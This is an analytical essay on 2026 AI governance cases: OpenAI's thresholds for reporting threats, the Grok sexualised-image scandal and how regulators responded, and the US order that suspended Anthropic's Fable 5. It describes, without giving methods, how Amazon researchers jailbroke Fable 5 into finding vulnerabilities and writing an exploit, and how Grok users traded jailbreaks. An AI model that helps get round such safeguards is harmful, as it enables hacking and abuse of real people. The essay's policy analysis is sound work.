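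A legal duty would require companies to report some threats, but lawmakers would still have to choose the threshold for reporting. If the law copied OpenAI's old test of imminent and credible risk, a conscientious company could still have decided not to report the attacker in June 2025.

Defenders of a high threshold fear a flood of reports about harmless users and the exposure of private conversations. Many people reacted this way before the attack, when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it scanned conversations and might report users. Al-Sibai's Futurism article described widespread anger. The Epoch Times commentary *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns of self-censorship and of police reading private chats, since the bill does not define the crisis services to which companies must refer users. Self-censorship could also lead to deaths if people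 with violent thoughts stop describing them anywhere that someone might notice.

The size of the flood would depend on the base rate, the share of users who are planning an attack. As in the earlier example of requests about network security, most of the people flagged would be harmless. In an invented example, 50 of a chatbot's 500 million users are planning an attack and reveal something of it to the chatbot. The automated system flags 40 of them, along with one in every 10,000 harmless users. Human reviewers then examine every flag and correctly uphold those on 36 of the 40 attackers.

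| Whom the company reports | Attackers | Harmless users | Harmless users per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the system flags | 40 | 50,000 | 1,250 |
| Those left after reviewers dismiss 98% of harmless cases | 36 | 1,000 | 28 |
| Those left after reviewers dismiss 80% of harmless cases | 36 | 10,000 | 278 |

Reporting every automated flag would be as bad as the critics fear. Officers who found nothing in a thousand cases would probably stop taking the reports seriously. With careful human review, the total falls to about 20 reports a week worldwide, which police forces could handle. But that number depends heavily on the reviewers' skill. If they dismiss 80 percent of harmless cases instead of 98 percent, the police receive nearly ten times as many reports.

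Reporting an attacker also doesn't guarantee that the police will stop the attack. If they prevented a quarter of the attacks reported to them, then with careful review, about 111 harmless people would be reported for each attack prevented. Many people would accept that to save several lives, although those 111 would include novelists and people in distress who had confided in a chatbot.

The objection is therefore strong against automatic reporting but much weaker against reporting after human review. An automated system had flagged the Tumbler Ridge account, staff had reviewed it and, according to the Journal, a dozen employees had debated it. Presumably few accounts reach that stage, but OpenAI has not said how many others its staff debated, or how many of those users turned out to be harmless.

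Child-safety reports already follow a route that might reduce both problems. OpenAI says it sends them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house that reviews them and passes them to the police. A similar body for threats of violence could employ trained assessors with no stake in the company's revenue, and could spare the police many of the harmless cases. Its job would be harder because most violent talk, unlike an abuse image, is lawful, and its meaning depends on who is speaking. More outsiders would also read private conversations. But if the law let the assessors consult police records, they could weigh a user's words alongside earlier police visits to the user's home, which OpenAI's reviewers could not do.

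## Sexualised images made with Grok, and how regulators in several countries responded

Much of the misuse of Grok took place in public, so people could find it without reading private conversations. Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok and offers it as a separate app and inside X, the social network Musk also controls. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports Virginia's allegation that all users received tools for generating and editing images in December 2025. An AFP report available on LexisNexis describes an "edit image" button that let people alter pictures with prompts such as "put her in a bikini". By the end of December, users were altering photographs of real women and children in this way and sharing the results on X.

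Anyone could see these images, so xAI knew little more about them than regulators did, whereas OpenAI knew more than the police before the Tumbler Ridge attack. xAI also had a known remedy, which was to make Grok refuse such requests. Virginia argues that most major AI developers had already built their products to do so.

There was more reason to doubt that xAI wanted to act. According to the Virginia lawsuit, xAI told Grok in its published instructions to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year.

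### What the company and the agencies did

X first warned its users but left the editing tool on. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes a statement from the start of January in which X's safety account threatened consequences for anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content. Grok then stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images. This probably meant fewer people misused it, but anyone willing to pay still could. Virginia's complaint is that this step "simply made that generation profitable".

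xAI announced limits on image editing for all Grok users late on 14 January, according to Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images*. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that xAI said it had blocked requests for sexualised images of real people and prevented users from making such images in places where they are illegal.

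| Date in 2026 | xAI and X | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Start of January | X warns users | |
| 5 January | | Ofcom, the British online-safety regulator, contacts X; the European Commission calls the images unlawful |
| 8 January | | The Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok |
| 9 January | X and xAI reply to Ofcom | |
| 12 January | | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| Before 14 January | Only paying users can generate or edit images | |
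| 14 January | Limits on image editing for all users | California opens an investigation |
| By 16 January | | Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines have banned Grok |
| 16 January | | California demands that xAI stop |
| 26 January | | The Commission opens a formal investigation |
| 3 February | | Ofcom finds that it cannot investigate illegal images made in the separate Grok app |
| 14 October | | Ofcom narrows its investigation |
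| 23 November | | Virginia and Oregon sue |

Firstpost's *‘I sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter’* reports that Japanese officials had asked X for immediate improvements and were still waiting for a reply in mid-January. Britain's data protection regulator opened its own investigation on 3 February.

### How many images Grok made

The Star reports that one group of researchers estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images. Vergnolle cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but does not explain how the group calculated it.

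The second number depends heavily on the method. With millions of images to assess, researchers usually examine a sample and scale up. In a hypothetical example, they check 10,000 of 3 million sexualised images and judge that 77 show children, so they estimate a total of about 23,000. Each image in the sample represents 300, so ten wrong guesses about whether someone is under 18 would change the total by 3,000. A few mistakes affect the larger estimate less, but it depends on what the researchers count as sexualised. Some of the pictures showed people in bikinis or underwear, and laws on such pictures differ between countries. Outside researchers also can't count images that users made in the separate app and never posted, so the estimates could be too low for Grok as a whole.

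Musk said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. His statement doesn't contradict the estimates, because a child in a sexualised pose need not be naked. It is also a weak defence in Britain, where possessing intimate images of children, including artificial ones, is illegal (Ofcom, 2026).

The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* gives a third figure, tens of thousands, for the ordinary pictures that users had used as source material. This is compatible with a total of millions of generated images, because a user can make many images from one photograph.

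If the rough total of 3 million images over two weeks is right, each further day of delay meant about 200,000 more. In November 2026 the company maintained that it had acted promptly once "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It could have switched off image editing in the first days of January while it worked on a narrower fix. Harmless users would have gone without a feature they had only just received, which seems a minor loss.

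### The powers each agency used

The table counts days from 1 January because X was already responding to complaints by then. The first images appeared earlier, so the true delays are up to about a week longer. A binding result here means a decision that cuts off the service, forces the company to change it or imposes a penalty.

| Agency | Power used | Days to first action | Days to formal investigation | Binding result |
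|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Temporary national bans | 15 at most | | The bans themselves, within 15 days |
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023 | 4 | 11 | None by 14 October (286 days) |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | 7 | 25 | None by 3 December (336 days) |
| California attorney general | State laws on public decency and deepfake pornography | 13 | 13 | None by 17 February (47 days); still investigating in April |

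Indonesia and Malaysia reached a binding result fastest because they restricted the service first and left the detailed questions for later. But their bans cut off everyone who used Grok for harmless purposes. The bans also protected residents only in part, since a user in another country could still edit an Indonesian woman's photograph and post it on X.

Ofcom contacted X sooner than any other agency in the table did. It gave X until 9 January to explain itself. X replied by the deadline, and Ofcom opened its investigation three days later. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, to update that assessment before making significant changes, and to take illegal material down quickly once they know of it. Ofcom judges whether a platform's systems meet these duties. It does not order the removal of particular posts or accounts, so it could not have cut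 off particular users' access as Anthropic did when it banned the hackers.

In Britain, Ofcom gathers evidence, issues a provisional notice if it finds grounds to, and considers the company's reply before deciding. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. On the day the investigation opened, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that victims would not accept any delay, according to Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X after reports AI chatbot Grok used to create sexualised*. Nine months later, Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had issued no provisional notice, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026).

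Ofcom can act faster by asking a court to make internet providers block a site, or to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw, and the court may make an interim order. But the law reserves this power for the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, and Ofcom has said it is unlikely to use it routinely because of the effect on free expression. In a separate case about a suicide forum, Ofcom planned to apply to court only after issuing a provisional decision and giving the provider time to respond. Once X announced its fix in mid-January, Ofcom would also have found it harder to show that the breach was continuing.

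The Act covered only part of the problem, because it regulates services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Grok's account on X fell within it because the images appeared on a social network. If someone made an illegal image in the separate Grok app, without a web search and without sharing it with other users there, the Act's duties on illegal content did not apply. Ofcom could only consider whether the app needed age checks for pornography. The police could still pursue the person who made or kept such an image, but pursuing thousands of anonymous users is slow.

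To preserve evidence, the European Commission first ordered X on 8 January to keep internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, extending an earlier order about X's algorithms, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* describes this as a preventive step, taken before any investigation existed. Under the Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms, X should have assessed the risks of Grok's new functions and reported on them before launch. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) makes X's failure to assess those risks in advance a central part of the case.

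Here the law already provided for control before release, which Posner recommends when the possible harm is large, but it relied on the company to assess its own risks. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Such a duty works only if somebody checks the assessment before the feature goes live, and nobody seems to have done so in December 2025.

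The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December 2026. It was also still investigating X's recommender systems, in a case opened in December 2023, so the Grok case is not unusually slow by its standards. *EC probes Grok, X* (Mann, 2026) reports that the Commission can impose interim measures while a case is open. Vergnolle notes that the American administration is pressing Europe to enforce the Act less. A separate European ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the week of 3 December, eleven months after the images appeared, and Vergnolle questions whether new rules are more useful than enforcing the old ones.

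California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could rely on a direct prohibition. One of the laws he cited in his cease-and-desist letter, on deepfake pornography, had come into force only two weeks earlier, CalMatters (2026) reports. Such a letter warns a company of possible legal action, but if the company refuses to comply, the attorney general has to persuade a court to order it to stop. A month later Bonta was still asking xAI to confirm that the conduct had ended, and said paying subscribers could still make some sexualised content, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

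### Did anyone stop the images?

None of the formal investigations restricted Grok. Where Grok stayed available, the only restrictions on making images were xAI's own, and the evidence on how well they worked is poor. Ofcom called X's measures "a welcome development" on 15 January, but it was responding to X's account of them and had not yet tested them.

Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that the measures left large gaps. It says users could still make the images through the separate app and website, and openly traded jailbreaks that the company was slow to fix. Rankin notes that both states drew heavily on press investigations, so multiple complaints add less independent evidence than one might expect. Still, the allegations are consistent with Bonta's February statement.

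Ofcom took a more promising approach in February and March, when its researchers planned to test X and Grok with their own accounts and devices, a step Digital Policy Alert lists as a "behavioural audit". Such a test shows what the product does without relying on the company's description, and repeating it over several months would show whether a fix had lasted. Ofcom's October update on the investigation gives no results for Grok. Without those results, or counts made the same way before and after 14 January, nobody outside the company can say how far the number of new images fell.

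The investigations may still do some good. A large fine could deter other companies from launching a similar tool, and a ruling that integrated chatbots belong in a platform's risk assessment would close the gap that Vergnolle found. Virginia and Oregon are seeking orders against further violations and the return of profits, and Virginia also wants $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. But the important decisions for the people in the photographs came in the first two weeks of January.

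### What moved xAI

xAI announced its broadest restrictions two days after Ofcom opened its investigation and on the same day that California opened one. The national bans came at about the same time. American lawmakers were also demanding that Apple and Google remove X and Grok from their app stores, which would have cut off new users worldwide. The law firm CMS, in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, attributes X's measures to this mounting pressure. That is plausible, but when so many things happen within days of each other, their timing cannot show which one mattered.

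Rankin presents the limit to paying users as a response to the bans in Indonesia and Malaysia and to the investigations that other countries were starting or widening. This sequence is weak evidence that the bans worked, because the article gives no dates for the bans or the limit, and a company may prepare a change for days before announcing it.

The January restrictions are better evidence that law had some influence, because they varied by country. xAI said it prevented users from making the images in places where they were illegal, which suggests that its lawyers helped decide where the restrictions applied. A company worried only about its reputation would have little reason to make that distinction, since a degrading image causes much the same outrage wherever someone makes it. The restrictions don't show whether the company feared fines, bans or private lawsuits, or whether it would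 have acted that week without the publicity.

A later episode separates the causes a little better. During its investigation, Ofcom found that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X under specific conditions. It told the company, which changed its systems immediately. This fault was not directly connected to the Grok images and had attracted much less attention, so a regulator's private complaint was probably enough to prompt the change. The fault may also have been easy to fix. Restricting a feature that xAI had promoted as a selling point was a bigger sacrifice, and the company might have resisted a private complaint about that.

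The gaps that Virginia alleges could have more than one explanation. Ofcom had no power over most images made in the separate app, so the company faced less legal pressure over them, at least in Britain. Those images also attracted less publicity, because they were not automatically shown to other people on X. Advertisers had a similar reason to care more about X than about the app, and any complaints they made in private would not appear in the public record.

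The Star reports that by April 2026 SpaceX, xAI's parent company, was warning that the inquiries could hurt its access to markets. The warning is good evidence that the company took the threat of exclusion seriously then, but weak evidence of what its managers feared in January. Their internal messages from that month could settle the question, but the Commission's order requires X to keep its documents on Grok only until 31 December 2026. The Commission has extended such an order once and has an obvious reason to do so again, because its case is still open.

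## The US order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026

Ofcom and the European Commission investigated Grok for most of 2026 without restricting it. The US government moved much faster in June, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models about a day after Amazon's chief executive reported a weakness in one of them. Officials and Anthropic had both seen Amazon's findings but disagreed about how dangerous the weakness was.

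Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying system. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations that would use it to defend computer networks. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. If those failed badly, anyone with an account could use hacking capabilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public.

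### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes how the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's staff had earlier spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None of these testers found a universal jailbreak. But within two days of the release, Amazon researchers got past the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

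Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the problem, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, then mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. But a source quoted in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

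| Date in June and July 2026 (Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy reports the weakness to Bessent |
| 12 June, morning | Senior officials meet to decide on a response |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by the company's account |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
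| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Every user has lost access |
| 26 June | The department lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with senior officials on 12 June and argued that the flaw was too narrow to justify withdrawing the model. Bessent told Amodei that he was making a bad decision, according to Politico reporting cited in Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. The letter came nearly three hours after the 90-minute deadline, which would have passed at 2:30 p.m.

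### How a rule about foreign nationals reached everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model to any other country or giving it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. It threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

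On its face, the letter left Americans free to use both models. But under US export law, Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. An Indian engineer on a temporary visa in California would therefore need to be covered by a licence, as would many of Anthropic's own employees. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

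Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality that evening and keep serving only Americans, so shutting off everyone was the only sure way to comply at once. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not their nationality. Many businesses had also built the models into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a company's foreign employees might reach a controlled model indirectly through such tools. Anthropic might then know which company had sent a request, but not which employee.

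Officials appear to have intended this. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports a US official's account of a call that night, in which Amodei told Lutnick that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The order was therefore a recall in practice, although export law covers transfers to foreigners and gives the department no obvious power over what an American does with a model at home.

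A much smaller restriction had worked a few weeks earlier, when the government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly did so. Anthropic knew who that customer was, but it could not pick out a suspicious foreign user of Fable 5 unless somebody identified the account.

### Export-control letters as an emergency power

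An American agency making a rule normally publishes a draft and considers public comments, which can take months. Lutnick avoided this by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export and takes effect immediately. The government doesn't publish these letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before announcing broader restrictions.

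The letter also needs fewer approvals than an ordinary licensing decision. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve these letters. Leaving them out saves time but removes three sets of officials who might have questioned the evidence.

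Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The other is a power to require licences where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The licence requirement applied to every foreign person, from a Canadian hospital to a Russian intelligence service. Mayer Brown finds a factual basis for the diversion risk in the models' reported hacking abilities, but no precedent for using that risk to justify such a broad requirement.

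It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under those controls, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it.

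The government's best reply is that access could eventually transfer much of the technology through distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude that version. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model should make access to it an export. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but thinks a blanket ban would have to rest on Anthropic's safeguards being inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

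An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, and the department withdrew the controls a week later. In his letter lifting the controls, described by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed on 2 June, made it voluntary for companies to show new models to the government before release. But Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to use against those that don't take part.

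### What each side says happened on 12 June

| Point in dispute | Officials and their allies | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| The release | Anthropic knew that a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway | The government explicitly approved the release |
| First contact that day | Officials spent hours from early in the day trying to persuade the company | Officials first asked for Amodei around noon, and he was on the phone within 75 minutes |
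| The evidence | The National Security Agency (NSA) had looked at Amazon's findings, and officials felt they had proof | The government supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw |
| The response | Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Anthropic disputed the danger but did not refuse to resolve the issue |

Most of these claims come from anonymous sources who had reason to protect their own side. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, made the charge of refusal under his own name. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that he based it on conversations with people inside and outside government, so he may not have heard the calls himself.

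Accounts of the government's approval differ even among Anthropic's defenders. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the company says it received explicit approval to deploy Fable 5. In the earlier Axios report, a source close to the company says only that Anthropic gave notice several times and the government did not object. Not objecting is much weaker than approving, and a written record of the exchange would show which the government did. Even explicit approval would not have bound the government to ignore a serious flaw discovered later.

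The two accounts of the refusal differ less than they seem to. Amodei argued that the flaw did not justify withdrawing Fable 5, and Anthropic kept the model running until the letter arrived. An official could fairly call that a refusal to pause. The charge that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw is harder to support, because nobody could have built and tested a good fix in 90 minutes, and the one officials eventually accepted took more than two weeks.

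Pausing was therefore the only quick option, and Anthropic could have done it without accepting the government's view of the danger. A suspension of two or three days would have let both sides run tests, and the company could have ended it without anyone's permission. Zvi condemns the order in *The Once And Future Fable #3* but still thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down. Anthropic held out on the grounds that every developer's safeguards have narrow flaws, so a rule of withdrawing a model whenever someone finds one would stop nearly all new releases. That is a good argument against a general rule but a much weaker one against a short pause while officials examined an urgent report.

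### How dangerous the flaw was

Both sides accepted that Amazon had got past a safeguard but disagreed about how much this would help an attacker. The NSA's reported confirmation does not settle that disagreement. The agency may have confirmed only that the method worked, or it may also have found that the method gave access to dangerous abilities unavailable elsewhere. The White House official who mentioned "proof" did not say which. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so the agency was not a neutral reviewer.

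Kessler, by contrast, testified that the order rested on the government's own evaluation, not on a phone call. Asked whether his bureau had made that evaluation, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre for AI. More than one agency may have examined the flaw, but the public evidence does not show what any of them had concluded by 5:21 p.m. on 12 June.

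Anthropic ran its own comparison and reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also reported that all eight other models it tested could produce the single exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If these results are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have done everything in Amazon's report with other models.

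But the tests covered only what Amazon's researchers had tried. Weak and strong models may both solve easy problems, so equal results on those don't show that the stronger model is harmless on hard ones. A more informative test would use the same method on well-defended software in which the weaker models find nothing. Anthropic maintains that the method exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but it did not publish such a test, and it had much to gain from a reassuring answer.

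The most useful outside opinion came from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, a firm that helps organisations handle vulnerability reports. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic gave her Amazon's research privately. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the flaws in the test code were either already publicly known or planted by the researchers, and she judges that the model was doing ordinary defensive work. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). However, Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and her business depends on defenders having good tools.

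She also predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was wrong about the fix, at least for the method in the report, because Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks it in over 99 percent of cases. Her prediction about defenders has held up better, since the new classifier also increased false alarms in routine coding.

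An attacker who can keep trying may still get through despite the 99 percent figure. If exactly 1 percent of attempts succeed and each attempt is independent, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts and a 63 percent chance after 100. In practice, repeated attempts would give Anthropic's monitoring more chances to detect the account, and the company says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure also applies only to the method Amazon reported, not to new ones.

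Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's tests. If those tests are reliable, the new classifier did little to reduce the danger, and defenders now face more false alarms for little benefit. The classifier would be much more useful if the method could have drawn out abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, but then the government had more reason for concern than Anthropic acknowledged.

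More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the controls, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). SC Media names Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, as the letter's leading signatory. The signatories know the field well, and many would have wanted the models for their own work. But Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's research, so the number of signatures adds little evidence about the flaw. O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Stamos later reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risks beyond those that other public models pose.

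CAISI's view might matter most, because the centre had the technical means to test the safeguards and belongs to the department that issued the order. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first changes as not good enough. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards may still have a gap that testers want closed. If CAISI did praise the old safeguards, that would weaken the case for an emergency recall, but the claim comes from a summary Anthropic published on the day the government lifted the controls.

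### Quick to impose, slow to lift

The government took roughly a day to go from Jassy's warning to a complete shutdown, much faster than any agency acted in the Grok case. It could move that quickly partly because Anthropic controlled the service and obeyed within five hours. A government order to withdraw a model still depends on the developer to carry it out.

The order lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's engineers met officials in Washington, but by 16 June the two sides had reached an impasse. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider currently impossible. Anthropic then worked on narrower changes, CAISI and the NSA asked for more, and the heads of several agencies gradually approved the result. Although Lutnick could impose the controls without other departments' agreement, several agencies had to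 be satisfied before he lifted them.

If the flaw was serious, much of this delay went on necessary repairs, but if it was trivial, all 19 days were wasted on a false alarm. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. They could still use Opus 4.8 and other companies' models, so they lost only whatever advantage Fable 5 had over those. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in their own networks had no equal substitute and went without it for at least two weeks.

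Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards. This makes sense if the main worry was who might be using the models, because the government could check a short list of American organisations. It also shows that bypassing Fable 5's safeguards cannot have been the whole reason for the order, since a Mythos 5 customer already had most of what a jailbreak of Fable 5 might provide.

Both sides showed more technical skill after the shutdown than before it. Anthropic's tests before release missed a weakness that Amazon found within two days, but Anthropic later built a classifier that stopped it. The government's testers apparently knew enough to reject an inadequate fix. The order itself was crude because it shut down both models entirely to stop one kind of request. An official could have proposed blocking all cybersecurity requests on Fable 5 for a few days, which would have annoyed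 programmers but not affected other users. No published account mentions such an offer from either side.

Each side also had information that the other lacked. Anthropic had the model and its users' conversations, which it keeps for 30 days for Fable 5. Because the model had been public for only three days, investigators could have searched every conversation since launch for other people using the same method. Anthropic did not report the result of any such search in its statements of 12 and 30 June. The government may have had intelligence that it did not share. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised this when discussing the jailbreak. If officials did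 suspect this, telling the company which accounts to examine could have stopped the group faster than arguing about safeguards.

Almost everyone who supplied evidence had money or reputation at stake. A recent funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and the company had filed confidentially to list its shares. A recall threatened both its revenue and its claim to be unusually careful. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and provides much of its computing, also stood to lose from the shutdown, so its warning is more credible than a rival's would have been. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, but the order covered only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials, but they remain unnamed, so outsiders can't tell whether any competes with Anthropic. Officials had reason to avoid blame for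 a cyberattack, and their earlier quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of Claude may have given them a political motive.

### What would have vindicated the government

The strongest defence of the order holds even if officials were wrong about the flaw. Loveless, an export lawyer, argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026) that a government that fears the spread of a dangerous capability should stop access first and judge the technical merits later. A company can switch a model back on, but a capability is hard to take back once a foreign intelligence service has it. This is a sound argument for acting on incomplete evidence on a Friday afternoon, but it weakens with each day that officials go without judging the merits. It would have suited an order that expired after 72 hours unless officials produced better evidence.

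Keeping the models offline longer needed a different kind of evidence. Officials could have shown that the bypass let Fable 5 break into systems that weaker models could not, or that it worked across many kinds of attack. Records of a hostile group using the bypass would have been even more persuasive. If secrecy was a concern, officials could have shown the evidence to experts with security clearance or to members of Congress in a closed session.

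The decision to lift the controls doesn't prove either side right. In the announcement quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, which implies that the fixes had reduced a real danger, but an agency that regretted its order might have used the same words. No attack through the flaw is known, but that is also poor evidence, because the model was available for only three days before the shutdown and the flaw was largely fixed when it came back.

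On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick asking for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of those who had prepared them (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026, published by Rep. Liccardo's office). They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested those models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had seen the facts and had a chance to respond. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting.

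## Company lists and government lists of who may use the strongest models

In late June 2026, US officials let roughly 100 companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Until that month, Anthropic had mostly decided for itself who could use its Mythos models, and OpenAI had done the same for the versions of its models with the fewest restrictions on hacking. The industry uses the term "trusted access" for giving a hazardous capability only to vetted users, such as people who defend computer networks. Whoever controls the list must decide before any misuse occurs, and can err by admitting an attacker (a miss) or leaving out a genuine defender (a false alarm).

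### Anthropic's invitations to Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, in early April and offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, who would use it to find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Most of these early members were American companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026).

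On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many of the organisations work in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic explained its choice by saying that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members it could affect more than 100 million people.

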